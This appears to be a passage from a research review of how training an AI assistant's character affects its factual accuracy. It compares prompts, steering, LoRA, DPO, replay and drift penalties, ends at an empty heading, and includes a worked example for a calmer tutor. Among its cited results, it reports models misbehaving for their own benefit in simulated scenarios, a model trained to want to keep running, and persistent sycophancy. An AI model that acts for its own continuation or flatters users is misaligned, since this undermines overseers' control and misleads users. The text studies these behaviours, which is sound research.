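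Training on some kinds of question also made the model worse at answering others. For example, training it on the locations of unfamiliar places could make it worse at naming the founders of companies. Gekhman and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned a general habit of giving answers that aren't based on its existing knowledge.

To counter the habit, they replaced the answers to the unknown training questions with "I don't know". The model then got 61.8% of the questions it answered right, and this didn't change with longer training, but it answered fewer than 60% of the questions. With longer training, the share of all questions it answered correctly fell from about 36% to 34%, compared with 43% to 39% without the new labels. So the labels roughly halved the drop, but the model also declined to answer some questions it would otherwise have got right.

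Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) later found similar effects with LoRA. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, they taught Llama 3.1 8B up to 3,000 unfamiliar facts. As the number of new facts grew, the model's TruthfulQA score fell. The model also became less likely to refuse to answer, and when the training data favoured certain answers, it gave them too readily. Mixing in facts that the model already knew reduced the damage but could slow the learning. With ten known facts for each of 3,000 new ones, the model learned only 48% of the new facts in ten epochs.

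The overused answers could reflect guessing, but they also resemble the shared shift that Palit and colleagues describe. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a related finding that answers learned in fine-tuning become more likely even in irrelevant contexts.

Chat data may be especially likely to teach the habit. Kutasov and colleagues suspect this is why models recalled Claude's constitution better after training on documents than on the same material in chats. This held whether the documents described what Anthropic wants Claude to be like, how Claude tends to behave or what Claude prefers.

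The researchers add that pretraining has made models used to learning facts from documents, while chats mostly teach them how to use facts they already have. But they say they don't fully understand the result. They tested only the newly taught material, so their results don't show whether the chats damaged older knowledge.

### A habit or a mix-up between similar names?

A habit of guessing explains why a model invents answers when it never knew the facts, but it is less clear why that habit would make the model worse at recalling facts it knew well. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* tests another explanation, that new facts interfere with old ones about similar things.

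Training on unknown facts caused the damage here too. After training only on facts already known to it, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model still answered 96% of other well-known questions correctly, compared with 78% when half of the training facts were unknown.

The researchers then taught the model to place invented locations in real countries. Some names combined parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random identifiers made of letters and digits. The model learned both kinds completely. With a million new facts, name-like locations lowered its accuracy on known facts by 39 points, while the identifiers lowered it by at most 4. Names that mixed the two styles fell in between. With 10,000 facts, the losses were 2.1 points for identifiers, 3.8 and 7.2 for the mixtures, and 10.3 for the most realistic names.

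A general habit of guessing should have done similar harm in every case, and so should a shortage of storage space. Interference predicts the observed order. If a model stores facts as links between its representation of a subject and an answer, learning one new fact changes an old one by roughly

change in an answer's score = step size × similarity to the new answer × overlap between the two subjects

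Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also makes "Greece" a more likely answer for Milan, because the model represents the two names similarly. A random identifier's representation overlaps much less with Milan's, so learning a fact about it does less harm.

This is good evidence against a habit of guessing on every question, but a narrower habit could still explain the result. In the off-model study, student models learned to use a bad style only when the prompt contained a particular label. An odd-looking identifier could act as a similar label, teaching the model to guess only when it sees one. If so, training on realistic names instead would spread the habit to questions about real places.

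The researchers acknowledge that interference may also leave a fact in place and only disrupt the model's access to it. The effect was smaller with ordinary training data. After SFT on 15,000 general instructions, accuracy on known facts was 7.4 points below the highest level reached in any of their runs but only 2.6 points below the starting model. A character dataset of mostly conversations about feelings would introduce few new names or facts, so it should cause little interference of this kind.

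### Telling the explanations apart

Researchers can distinguish the explanations by testing the same facts in several ways. These are the results that each explanation would lead them to expect:

| Test | Overwriting | Lost access | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | Right answer no more common than by luck | Right answer in some replies | Right answer in some replies |
| Prefilling | No improvement | Accuracy rises | Accuracy may rise |
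| Brief retraining on other facts | Accuracy stays low | Accuracy returns quickly | Accuracy returns quickly |
| Probing | Fact not detectable | Fact detectable | Fact detectable |
| Questions the model can't answer | No clear change | No clear change | More inventions, fewer refusals |

Repeated sampling is the easiest test, since it needs no access to the weights. Gekhman and colleagues' procedure for classing facts as unknown works well here. After fine-tuning on other facts, their models answered no more than 3.2% of the "unknown" test questions correctly, so the label was rarely wrong. A few right answers can come from luck, particularly when there are few plausible choices. In the off-model study, allowing up to 64 attempts per problem narrowed the gap between the trained and original models but didn't close it.

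In prefilling, the researcher writes the opening of the reply and lets the model finish it. The opening might be "The Suez Canal opened in", taken from the original model's answer. If the model continues with 1869, the new style was blocking the date. An opening can also give away part of the answer, so the test needs a control. In the off-model study, openings from the original Qwen helped the trained Qwen much more than they helped Llama models, which suggests that the openings restored Qwen's old style and didn't just supply hints.

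Zheng and colleagues used brief retraining as their test, which works only if the retraining leaves out the facts being tested. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) notes that relearning is an established way to check whether a model has unlearned something. Quick recovery is good evidence that a fact survived, but slow recovery doesn't prove that it was lost. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), a network learned an artificial grammar and then trained on text that left out some of the rules. The longer it trained on that text, the longer it took to relearn the missing rules. It even took longer to relearn the lowest-level rules than an untrained network took to learn them, because training first had to undo their suppression.

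Probing means training a small classifier to read a fact from the model's internal activations. The classifier has to work on facts outside its training data, or it may just have memorised the answers. Even then, it shows only that the information is present, and the model may be unable to use it. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings* also cites evidence that internal accessibility predicts how well a model will recover overall, but doesn't reliably predict which facts will return. Palit and colleagues' edit to the weights is more convincing than a probe, because the edited model itself gives the right answer.

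None of these four tests separates guessing from lost access, because a model that guesses may still store the fact. To separate the two, researchers can ask the model about invented people or other subjects it can't have information about, and compare how often it makes up an answer before and after training.

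## Should prompting and steering be exhausted before training?

It takes several careful tests to find out whether training has erased a fact or only made it harder to retrieve. A developer who changes an assistant's character with a system prompt avoids that question, because a prompt doesn't change the weights. This is one reason for the common rule of thumb that developers should train only after they have improved the prompt, and perhaps tried activation steering, until neither helps any further.

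It makes sense to try a prompt first, because it takes little effort and the developer needs the result anyway as a baseline for a trained model. But prompts and steering also made models less accurate in several experiments, sometimes by more than training did, so the evidence doesn't support exhausting both before training.

### Why start with a prompt?

A developer can undo a prompt at once. When GPT-4o became sycophantic in April 2025, a new system prompt quickly removed much of the harm, while going back to the old weights took about a day. Deleting a prompt also restores exactly the model the developer had already tested, so those results still apply. Fine-tuning produces a new model, and the developer has to test everything again.

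Prompts also make it easier to find the cause of a problem. If accuracy drops, the developer can soon narrow the fault down to a sentence by repeatedly deleting half of the prompt and asking the same questions again. Doing the same with a dataset of several thousand responses takes a new training run for each part removed. A prompt can't overwrite facts the model has learned, so the developer can rule that out as the reason for a lower score.

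Being able to reverse a change quickly matters more when its harm is hard to detect. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm version of Mistral-Small gave many more wrong answers in free text, but its MMLU score didn't change. A developer who relied on MMLU would have missed these errors before release. A prompt can cause hidden damage too, but a developer can remove the prompt in minutes.

Prompts also tend to outlast the model, since they usually work on the next one with few changes. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 nano, a model released in April 2025. Anyone who had trained a character into it had to start again after about 18 months.

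### Who recommends this order?

OpenAI's *Model optimization* tells developers to write tests first, then work on the prompt, and to fine-tune only for some uses. It adds that prompting "may be all you need". An older Anthropic guide lists ten reasons to prefer prompting, including speed, cost and readability. Another is that fine-tuning risks catastrophic forgetting, while prompting "maintains the model's broad capabilities". The later *Prompt engineering overview* no longer compares the two methods.

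Andrew Ng (2025) takes a similar view in *When to Fine-Tune — and When Not To*. He usually turns to fine-tuning only after prompting and simple agentic workflows have fallen short, and he thinks perhaps 75% of the teams he sees using it could get good results without it. *Is Fine-Tuning Still Valuable?* gives the strongest version of this advice, which is to do as much prompt engineering as possible before fine-tuning.

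Microsoft's *When to use Azure OpenAI fine-tuning* also advises against starting with fine-tuning, but its reason is different: without a result from prompting, a developer can't know whether training has improved anything. This reason only supports having a baseline, which a developer can get without trying every possible prompt.

All this advice comes from experience with customers and projects. No study seems to have tested the rule, for instance by having some teams exhaust prompting first while others start training straight away.

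Demonstrations of training don't always include the comparison either. In the OpenAI guide that uses DPO to make a support agent more cheerful, GPT-4.1 mini scored 2.5 out of 4 for enthusiasm before training, with a system prompt that said only that it was a customer-support assistant. The same model wrote the cheerful responses in the preference pairs, using a one-sentence prompt that described an outrageously friendly agent. So prompting could already produce the desired tone, and the baseline doesn't show whether DPO works better than that prompt.

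Many of OpenAI's customers can no longer fine-tune its models, because the company closed its fine-tuning service to new organisations in May 2026. Existing customers won't be able to start new training jobs from 6 January 2027. After that, a developer who wants to train a character will need an open model or another provider.

### Three methods on the same traits

Handa, Wu and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing whether prompting and steering should be tried before training. In *Personality as a Probe for LLM Evaluation*, they compared the three methods by trying to give two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, high levels of each of the five main personality traits. For prompting, they showed the model example answers for all five traits and told it to strongly adopt one trait. For training, they ran SFT with LoRA on examples of one trait at a time. They tried steering only on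 Gemma.

A classifier then measured how much more often the responses showed the intended trait, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers also tested the models on MMLU and on GAIA, a set of practical tasks for AI assistants. These are the average changes over the five traits, with the two test scores in percentage points:

| Model and method | Trait strength | MMLU | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, prompting | +0.69 | −7 | +8 |
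| Gemma, LoRA | +0.74 | −7 | −6 |
| Gemma, steering | +0.39 | −26 | −7 |
| Llama, prompting | +0.65 | −2 | −2 |
| Llama, LoRA | +0.75 | −1 | +2 |

Handa and colleagues conclude that training gives the strongest traits but reduces performance the most, and that prompting reduces it little. Their averages support the first claim better than the second. On MMLU, training and prompting lowered Gemma's score by the same amount, and neither lowered Llama's much. Prompting clearly did better than training only for Gemma on GAIA. Steering produced the weakest traits and by far the largest loss on MMLU.

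Training's lead over prompting in trait strength comes almost entirely from agreeableness. Training raised that trait by 0.97 in Gemma and 0.95 in Llama, while prompting raised it by 0.50 and 0.32. On the other four traits, prompting did as well as training or slightly better. Since agreeableness is the closest of the five to warmth, a developer who wants a warm assistant may have more reason to train than one who wants an outgoing or conscientious one. But making Gemma agreeable lowered its MMLU score by 13 points with training and 7 with prompting. Llama's score fell by only 3 points with training and 1 with prompting.

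Prompting Gemma lowered its MMLU score by 6 to 8 points for every trait, which suggests that the instruction to play a role, rather than any particular personality, caused the loss. The losses from training ranged from none for extraversion to 15 points for neuroticism, so the trait, or the training examples of it, affected the size of the loss.

The numbers are rough because Handa and colleagues ran each test once, used only part of each benchmark and measured each method against its own baseline. A difference of a few points between two methods may not be real, but steering's 26-point loss is harder to dismiss.

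### Warm prompts can lower accuracy too

Both teams in the dispute over warmth also tried making models warm with a prompt. Ibrahim and colleagues used the instructions that had produced their warm training data as a system prompt for Llama 70B, Qwen 32B and GPT-4o. The models became less accurate, but the drop was usually smaller than after training and less consistent across models and tests. Accuracy fell most when the user stated a false belief, by up to 14 points for Qwen and 12 for Llama.

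Forgetting can't explain these losses, so they are further evidence that a warm manner can itself change what a model tells people. They also show that the assurance in Anthropic's older guide was too strong, because a prompted model may give more wrong answers even though the prompt leaves its knowledge in place.

Shi and colleagues compared eight system prompts on GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B. Four formed a scale from a minimal prompt for direct answers without emotional language to one that strongly prioritized emotional connection. In the fifth, they asked for warmth in every reply, as Ibrahim and colleagues had done. In the last three, they set conditions on the warmth by putting accuracy first, warning against sycophancy, or asking for warmth about emotional matters and directness about facts (selective empathy).

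GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 73.2% to 62.0% when it was prompted to be warm in every reply. Over 500 questions, that drop is far too large to be chance, though the strict scoring may account for some of it. The selective prompt avoided the loss and gave the highest TriviaQA score of all eight prompts. On GSM8K's mathematics problems, accuracy fell steadily from 91.5% to 84.6% as the prompts became warmer, but it stayed within about a point of the baseline with the selective prompt.

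The same prompts affected Llama differently. Its GSM8K score rose from 39.0% to 64.6% when the prompt asked for warmth in every reply. Shi and colleagues think the longer prompt helped the model reason. The minimal prompt may also have lowered its score, because a model told to answer directly may not write out its working. But the warm prompt halved Llama's score on a test of medical reasoning, from 43.4% to 21.7%. A developer therefore can't assume that a prompt harmless in one model, or on one subject, will be harmless in another.

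None of the eight prompts reduced sycophancy much. When forced to choose between agreeing and disagreeing with the user, GPT-4o-mini still gave the sycophantic answer 89% of the time under the best prompt, and Llama did so 77% of the time. Shi and colleagues conclude that prompts aren't robust enough for reliable control, and give this as a reason to try training. But training did worse on the same test, with Llama still sycophantic about 90% of the time after their most successful SFT run. When prompts fail, training is worth testing, but it may fail too.

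### Expert personas

Developers often begin a prompt by telling the model that it is an expert. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, tested this with 12 personas. Eight were experts in fields such as mathematics or writing, and the other four were defined by behaviour, such as a critic or a safety monitor. A professional role isn't quite the same as a character, but prompting for either works in the same way.

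The shortest version of the expert personas lowered accuracy on MMLU from 71.6% to 68.0%, and the longest lowered it to 66.3%. In one example, a model correctly calculated the chance of rolling at least 3 with two dice when it had no persona, but miscounted the outcomes when told it was a mathematics expert. Hu and colleagues suggest that the extra text shifts a model toward following instructions and away from recalling what it learned in pretraining.

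Longer personas also had larger benefits. The full description of a safety monitor raised the model's refusal rate on manipulative harmful requests from 53.2% to 70.9%, about twice the gain from the shortest version. Adding detail to a prompt can therefore strengthen both the behaviour and the side effects, which is a problem for developers who try to fix every remaining fault by lengthening the prompt.

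Hu and colleagues also used LoRA to train models on answers written with the personas, and then tested them without a persona prompt. These are the MMLU scores:

| Model | Original | Expert prompt | Trained on persona answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4 | 46.3 | 68.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 71.7 | 69.0 | 67.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 59.8 | 58.4 | 59.7 |

Llama's results probably exaggerate training's advantage over prompting. Llama scored 21.8% on the social science questions with the expert prompt, below the 25% expected from guessing, so the prompt must have disrupted the way Llama answered. Training didn't seem to lower Llama's accuracy, but that may be because the training achieved little. The prompts made all three models refuse more harmful requests, while the trained models refused slightly fewer than the originals.

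Hu and colleagues propose applying the persona only where it helps. The model answers practice questions with and without a persona, then judges which answers are better. A small classifier learns to predict from a question whether the persona will improve the answer, and switches the trained LoRA matrices on or off. In Qwen, the classifier switched them on for about 6% of MMLU questions and about three quarters of harmful requests. Qwen kept its MMLU score and about half of the increase in refusals that the persona prompt produced. Llama also kept its MMLU score, but its refusals didn't increase.

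This agrees with the result for selective empathy. Both methods avoided most of the harm by not applying the character to factual questions, one through an instruction and the other through training. A developer's choice of where to apply a character may therefore matter as much as how they produce it.

### The cost of steering

Steering has the same appeal as a prompt, in that the developer can switch it off and the weights never change. At a chosen layer, the software replaces the model's activations h with

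h + αv

where v is the trait direction and α sets the strength. Raising α strengthens the trait up to a point. But the software usually makes the same addition for every token, including the ones where the model is recalling a date. A large α can also push the activations to values that the later layers rarely met in training, which may be why heavily steered models sometimes write nonsense.

In 2025 another group of researchers measured this side effect while using steering to repair models. They had fine-tuned the models on flawed data, such as wrong answers to mathematics problems, which had made them more malicious, more sycophantic and more likely to invent facts. Subtracting the direction for the unwanted trait reversed these changes but could also lower the models' MMLU scores.

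Steering can lower benchmark scores by unpredictable amounts. When Handa and colleagues steered Gemma 2B towards openness, its MMLU score fell by 3 points, but when they steered it towards agreeableness, the score fell by 45. A model of that size normally scores well below 70% on MMLU, so a 45-point loss probably left it below the 25% expected from guessing, with many replies containing no usable answer. The researchers chose among only four layers, and a more careful search might have found a setting that did less damage.

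That search also takes work. Steering held up well in two of the three models when Maiya and colleagues tried to make personas drop their character, so it can be worth trying. But these results give no reason to require developers to exhaust steering before training a LoRA.

### Reasons to train sooner

Other text can override a prompt, as often happened when Maiya and colleagues told prompted models to stop role-playing. A prompt alone is therefore a poor choice for an assistant that has to withstand manipulation, even if it answers benchmark questions accurately.

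Prompts also don't work for every trait. Reassurance only partly reduced Gemma's distressed responses, and prompting produced much less agreeableness than training did. Some styles are hard to put into words. Ng, who otherwise argues for restraint in fine-tuning, often considers it the better way to teach a particular style of communication. Ng's team fine-tuned a model to sound like Ng because a person's speech contains too many small habits to list in a prompt. Training examples can convey these habits without anyone identifying them.

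Another objection is that a prompt can hide a fault that someone ought to fix. If a model tends to despair, an instruction to stay calm helps only in conversations that include it. Other developers who build on the same model write their own prompts and run into the same problem. Developers who have removed the symptom from their own product also have less reason to look for the cause. Soligo and colleagues would rather fix Gemma's post-training.

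This last objection applies to fine-tuning as well, because a round of DPO on a finished model is also a patch, and a harder one to remove. The objection is a reason to fix the earlier training, but usually only the company that made the model can do that. Everyone else realistically has to choose between two patches, and the objection is then a reason to choose the one that is easier to see and remove.

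Training can also be cheaper than prompting, because the provider charges for the system prompt with every request, and a long one becomes expensive in a busy product. In some experiments, prompting also did more damage than training. In BIG5-CHAT, for example, a one-line trait prompt lowered a large Llama's MMLU score much more than SFT did.

### Exhaust first or compare first?

"Exhaust first" means that a developer may not train until prompting can't improve the results any further. Under "compare first", the developer puts a fixed amount of work into a good prompt, measures the result and compares it with the result of a small training run.

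A simple calculation shows why there should be a limit. Suppose that one more round of work on the prompt costs c and has a probability p of solving the problem, and that a training project costs T. The round is worthwhile if

p × T > c

because success saves the cost of training. If a round takes half a day and training takes ten days, another round makes sense as long as it has more than a 5% chance of success. The first round almost always passes this test. If Ng's 75% applied to a typical project, prompting would be worth trying even if it cost nearly three quarters as much as training. But p falls as the obvious ideas run out, and long before there is nothing left to try, it will drop below the limit. T should also include the cost of testing the trained model and of any damage the tests miss, which justifies more patience with prompts than the training bill alone would suggest.

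Trying many prompts also makes the best one look better than it is. Suppose a developer writes 20 prompts that all have a true accuracy of 80%, and tests each on a different set of 200 questions. The highest score will be about 85% by luck. Using the same questions for every prompt reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. The more prompts a developer tries, the more important it is to set aside some questions for a final check.

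Comparing the methods first fits the evidence better than exhausting prompting and steering before training. Their ranking changed with the model, the trait and the test, so no fixed order can be right for everyone. Work on the prompt is still useful if training follows, because a good prompt can be used to generate the training responses, as it was for the calmer Gemma. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* also recommends putting the best prompt into every training example, especially when there are fewer than 100 of them.

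### An example: a calmer assistant

Suppose a company uses an open model of about 27 billion parameters as a programming tutor. When a student rejects several answers in a row, the model's replies become frantic, with long apologies. The company wants the replies to stay calm without an increase in factual errors.

1. **Write the tests.** The developer prepares 300 conversations in which the user keeps rejecting answers, and 1,000 factual questions that the model answers in free text, half of them with a sad remark. The aim is that fewer than 2% of conversations turn frantic and that accuracy falls by no more than 3 points. To pass, the model may turn frantic in at most one of the 300 conversations. If the true rate were 2%, a result that good would occur only about 2% of the time. *Stop here if* the current model passes, or if another suitable model does. Highly frustrated replies were very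 rare in the models outside Google's families that Soligo and colleagues tested, so switching models may be the cheapest solution of all.

2. **Write a short, selective prompt.** It might tell the model to acknowledge a failed attempt in one sentence and to say so if a task looks impossible. It shouldn't mention factual questions. The developer tries out several versions on a separate set of practice conversations. Removing the model's own despairing replies from the conversation is also worth a try, because those replies made Gemma's distress worse. *Stop when* a version passes both tests, or when two new versions in a row bring no improvement.

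3. **Try steering, if the software allows it.** The developer starts with a weak setting and increases it step by step, measuring calm and accuracy each time. *Stop when* the model passes, or as soon as accuracy has fallen by 3 points. If the accuracy limit comes first, steering isn't suitable for this model. A developer who can't easily reach the activations should skip this step.

4. **Run a small DPO pilot.** The model's calm answers under the best prompt become the chosen responses, and its frantic answers become the rejected ones. If the company will always send that prompt, it can stay in the training examples. If the model has to be calm without it, the developer removes it, as Soligo and colleagues did. For SFT, OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* recommends starting with 50 examples and rethinking the task or the prompt if they have no effect. The right number for DPO may be different,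 and the calmer Gemma took 280 pairs. *Stop if* the pilot changes nothing, and read the pairs before adding more. If it helps, add pairs until the model passes or accuracy reaches the limit.

5. **Compare the finalists.** The developer tests the best prompt, the trained model and the two together on conversations and questions that no earlier step has used. If the prompt does about as well as the trained model, the company should use the prompt, because it can withdraw it within minutes. If neither passes, the company should choose a different model or report the fault to the model's maker.

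A developer who follows "exhaust first" would stay on the second step as long as they had new ideas to try. Here, the developer moves on after two failed attempts and tests the prompt again in the final comparison.

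## How can character be trained without losing facts?

Developers can protect a model's factual knowledge while training its character by keeping the model close to its starting point, removing unwanted differences from the preference pairs, adding pairs that reward accuracy, or introducing the character during pretraining. Researchers have rarely tested these safeguards on open-ended recall. Most of the evidence comes from science questions, benchmark averages or facts that the model had learned shortly before the test.

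### Mixing in the model's own answers

Training on a character dataset written by another model can damage abilities unrelated to the character. One remedy is replay, which here means mixing in ordinary answers that the model wrote before training. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tested replay on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. They started with 9,963 responses in which Claude Opus reasons from a philosophy of impermanence, which Li and colleagues had used to make an AI less inclined to do harm in its own interest. They then added Qwen's own answers to 2,956 unrelated requests, which made up about 23% of the total.

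They measured ability with GPQA's graduate-level science questions. To measure the character, they used two simulated scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave for its own benefit:

| Training data | GPQA accuracy | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 40–46% |
| Claude's responses | 48% | 2–3% |
| Claude's responses mixed with Qwen's ordinary answers | 69% | 4% |
| Claude's responses first, Qwen's ordinary answers afterwards | 71% | 41% |
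| Responses in the same philosophy written by Qwen | 61% | 12% |

Mixing ordinary answers into the character training data restored nearly all of the lost accuracy and kept most of the character. Training on ordinary answers afterwards also restored the accuracy but erased the character. A developer who discovers the loss of accuracy after training should therefore repeat the training with a mixed dataset instead of trying to repair the finished model.

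The extra answers have to resemble the model's own. When Claude Sonnet answered the same 2,956 requests, GPQA accuracy was only 39%, compared with 72% for Qwen's answers in the same comparison. The SFT loss explains why. If the answers are random samples from the original model π₀, their average loss under the trained model π is

average SFT loss = KL(π₀, π) + constant

The constant is the original model's average loss on its own answers, which training can't change. Lowering the loss therefore pulls the model back towards the original on those prompts, whereas training on Sonnet's answers would pull it towards Sonnet. This directly affects only the prompts in the mix, so a developer worried about recall should include plain factual questions. The original model's answers will contain some errors, but only ones it already makes.

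Replay adds little work, since the model can write a few thousand answers quickly. But GPQA tests reasoning as well as knowledge, and part of the loss came from questions the model never finished answering. When all the weights were trained, the model that learned only from Claude's responses gave a final answer about 71% of the time, compared with 98% for the original model and 96% for the one trained with replay mixed in. That model was also less accurate on the questions it finished. These models were not tested on TriviaQA.

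### Making the examples more like the model's own writing

Developers can also change the character examples themselves. De la Fuente and Conmy trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to show concern for animals or a wish to keep running. GPT-4.1 wrote the training responses, and then GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet or Qwen itself rewrote them to make the reasons for the behaviour more explicit. GPQA accuracy was about 73% before training. It fell to 67–69% with Qwen's rewrites and to 57–60% with those by the other two models.

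GPT-4.1's rewrites produced the stronger character, however, so the developer has to balance a stronger character against the loss of facts. Rewrites by a larger Qwen model did about as little damage as the student's own, which suggests that similarity to the student's usual writing matters more than which model wrote them. A 400-question sample of MMLU showed no clear difference between the versions.

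Self-written examples don't remove the problem, as the 61% in the table shows. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) similarly reports that data generated once by the initial model didn't prevent forgetting, but regenerating it at every epoch reduced forgetting substantially. As the model changes, its old responses become less like what it would now write. The drawback is that each epoch needs another round of generation.

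Another option is to gradually rewrite a stronger model's examples until they are closer to what the student model would write. In *Finetuning with Sampling* (2026), SFT on these rewrites could beat reinforcement learning at both learning a new task and keeping old abilities.

*SoFT* (2026) keeps the examples the same but changes the training target. Ordinary SFT pushes the probability of every token in an example towards 100%. SoFT sets a minimum probability for the token, such as 50%, and its target is the closest distribution to the starting model's that meets this minimum. If the starting model gives the token 2%, the target raises it to 50% and lowers the other tokens' probabilities in proportion. If the starting model already gives it 80%, the target is the same as the starting model's probabilities, so there is no push to change them. Models trained with SoFT drifted about a tenth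 as far from the starting model as those trained with SFT. But SoFT would still push a false date in an example up to 50%, so the facts in the examples still need to be checked.

A cruder method is to leave the least likely tokens out of the loss. When de la Fuente and Conmy left out the 5% of tokens to which the original Qwen gave the lowest probability, GPQA accuracy was 63% and misconduct was 4%. This could also help preserve facts, since those tokens may include false dates. But adding this method to replay raised misconduct from 4% to 14%, so combining safeguards can weaken the character without preserving more ability.

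### Penalties for drifting

A KL penalty keeps the model close to its starting point more directly. Developers can also track how far the model drifts from that point, which Shenfeld and colleagues found predicts forgetting. Measuring this drift requires no data beyond the new training prompts, so a sudden rise can give developers reason to investigate even before they run a factual test.

Maiya and colleagues combined several restraints of this kind, so their results don't show which one helped. Every such penalty also limits the change the developer wants. If the penalty is too strong, the model keeps its facts because it has hardly learned the character.

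Yamamoto and Kawahara use a penalty that, unlike the likelihood term, may avoid teaching errors in the chosen response:

penalty = max(0, log π₀(y | x) − log π(y | x))

Here y is the response that training should favour. The penalty is 2 if y's log-probability falls from −40 to −42, and zero if it rises to −35. This discourages updates that make y less likely than it was at the start, without pushing its probability higher. Yamamoto and Kawahara use the penalty to protect correct answers. It could also protect chosen responses in character training, though it has no track record for that use.

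### LoRA and low learning rates

LoRA alone offers little protection against losing facts. When de la Fuente and Conmy trained only on Claude's responses, GPQA accuracy fell to 48% with LoRA and to about 50% when they trained all the weights. More dependably, LoRA lets the developer restore the original model by removing the added matrices.

There is better evidence for a low learning rate. Yamamoto and Kawahara trained Llama 3 8B with their variant of DPO and tested it on stories from its earlier training. At the learning rate from the original DPO paper, accuracy ended the run 6 points below its peak. Halving the rate reduced that drop to 1.2 points and raised peak accuracy from 56.6% to 59.2%. Halving it again lowered the peak to 58.0%.

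With a constant learning rate, the total change to the weights is roughly proportional to the rate times the number of steps, so stopping early has much the same effect as lowering the rate. A sensible routine is to save the model at intervals, test each version's character and factual recall, and keep the earliest one whose character is strong enough.

### Pairs that differ only in the trait

DPO largely preserves a model's factual knowledge only when both responses in a pair contain the same facts, so the developer should make the two responses differ only in the trait being trained.

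A developer can build a matched pair by having the model rewrite its own plain answer in character, keeping every fact and roughly the same length. A second model then compares the facts in the two versions and discards pairs that disagree. The developer should also read a sample, since the checking model can miss errors. This method takes two extra model calls per pair, and the work on discarded pairs is wasted.

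Some traits are hard to express at equal length. Yamamoto and Kawahara describe an earlier remedy called tie training, which adds pairs of equally good responses that differ only in the unwanted feature and randomly labels one of each pair as preferred. For a warm character, each pair could be a long and a short answer that are equally warm. Because the labels are random, the model learns that length doesn't determine which response is preferred.

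DPO can lower the probability of both responses in a pair when they are very similar. Matched pairs therefore work best with a likelihood term or the penalty described above, and the developer should check that the chosen responses haven't become much less likely.

### Preference pairs that reward accuracy

Preference training can also teach accuracy directly. In 2023, Tian and colleagues used questions from a particular domain, and in 2024 FLAME used fact-seeking requests filtered from an existing dataset. Both used automatic fact-checking to choose between responses and then trained with DPO. This work showed that it is better to compare responses the model wrote itself, because training on unfamiliar reference facts can increase hallucination.

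In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) developed the approach further with Llama 3.1 8B. They had the model write ten answers to each question, reasoning before each one. Software split the answers into claims and checked each one against web search results. Of two answers, the one with the larger share of supported claims (its precision) became the chosen response.

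Such pairs invite a shortcut. An answer with eight correct claims out of ten has a precision of 80%, while an answer with only two claims, both correct, has 100%. A model trained on many pairs like this learns to say less. The researchers therefore kept only pairs whose lengths differed by no more than 10% and whose precision differed by more than 10 points. These are the averages over six sets of questions that call for long answers:

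| Model | Precision | Correct claims per answer | Preferred to the original's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| SFT | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| SFT, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

When answers were matched for length, the DPO model gave slightly more correct claims than the original model, but a GPT-4o judge usually preferred the original's answers. Accuracy can improve while answers become less useful. For example, in an early reinforcement learning run, a model asked about the immigration lawyer Leon Wildes said little about him and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

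To prevent this, Chen and colleagues used a reward with three parts:

reward = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if the answer beats the original model's, otherwise 0)

F is the number of supported claims, and T is the total number of claims. The three parts reward precision, detail and overall quality. The main model used no separate reward for detail (λ = 0) and a weight of 0.1 for quality. When trained without the quality part, the model gave answers that GPT-4o preferred only 43.5% of the time.

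The gains reflect both reasoning and preference training. Higher precision doesn't prove that the model can recall more facts, since leaving out doubtful claims also raises precision. The researchers trained and tested with versions of the same fact-checking method and had no human check. For a character dataset, a developer could apply the same idea by sampling several responses that all show the trait and preferring the most accurate one, though fact-checking would be the main expense.

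### Cancelling differences in style

Pairs meant to teach accuracy can also teach style by accident. Yamamoto and Kawahara's style-debiased DPO counters this by reversing the preference whenever a judge model finds that the rejected answer is correct and differs from the reference answer only in style. Training multiplies the loss on these reversed pairs by

w = p/(1 − p)

where p is the share of pairs with a wrong answer. Suppose two answers in five are wrong, so that w is 2/3. The two ordinary pairs push towards the reference style with a total strength of 2, and the three reversed pairs push away from it with a strength of 3 × 2/3, which is also 2. The style signal cancels, and the difference between right and wrong answers remains. This holds exactly only at the start of training, and only if the style difference is the same in every pair.

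The effect was largest on a test of facts that change over time. A Llama model trained on documents containing the facts answered 88.5% of the questions correctly. Ordinary DPO lowered its accuracy to 73.8%, while the style-debiased version raised it to 98.2%. About 85% of the rejected answers had been correct, so this is strong evidence that ordinary DPO can make a model worse at stating facts it has learned. However, each figure comes from a single run.

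The method reduced general ability only slightly. The average over six benchmarks, including MMLU and TruthfulQA, fell by 0.8 points in the story experiment and 1.3 points in this one. In the story experiment, the earlier training on documents had lowered the average by 6.3 points. Half of the preference data were general-purpose pairs, which helped limit the loss, though it is unknown by how much. Training for too long also made some responses repeat themselves until they reached the length limit.

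Style-debiased DPO can't instil a character because it is designed not to change style. It could therefore be useful after character training, to improve the model's access to facts without pushing it back to a neutral tone. Nobody appears to have tried this.

### Putting the character into pretraining

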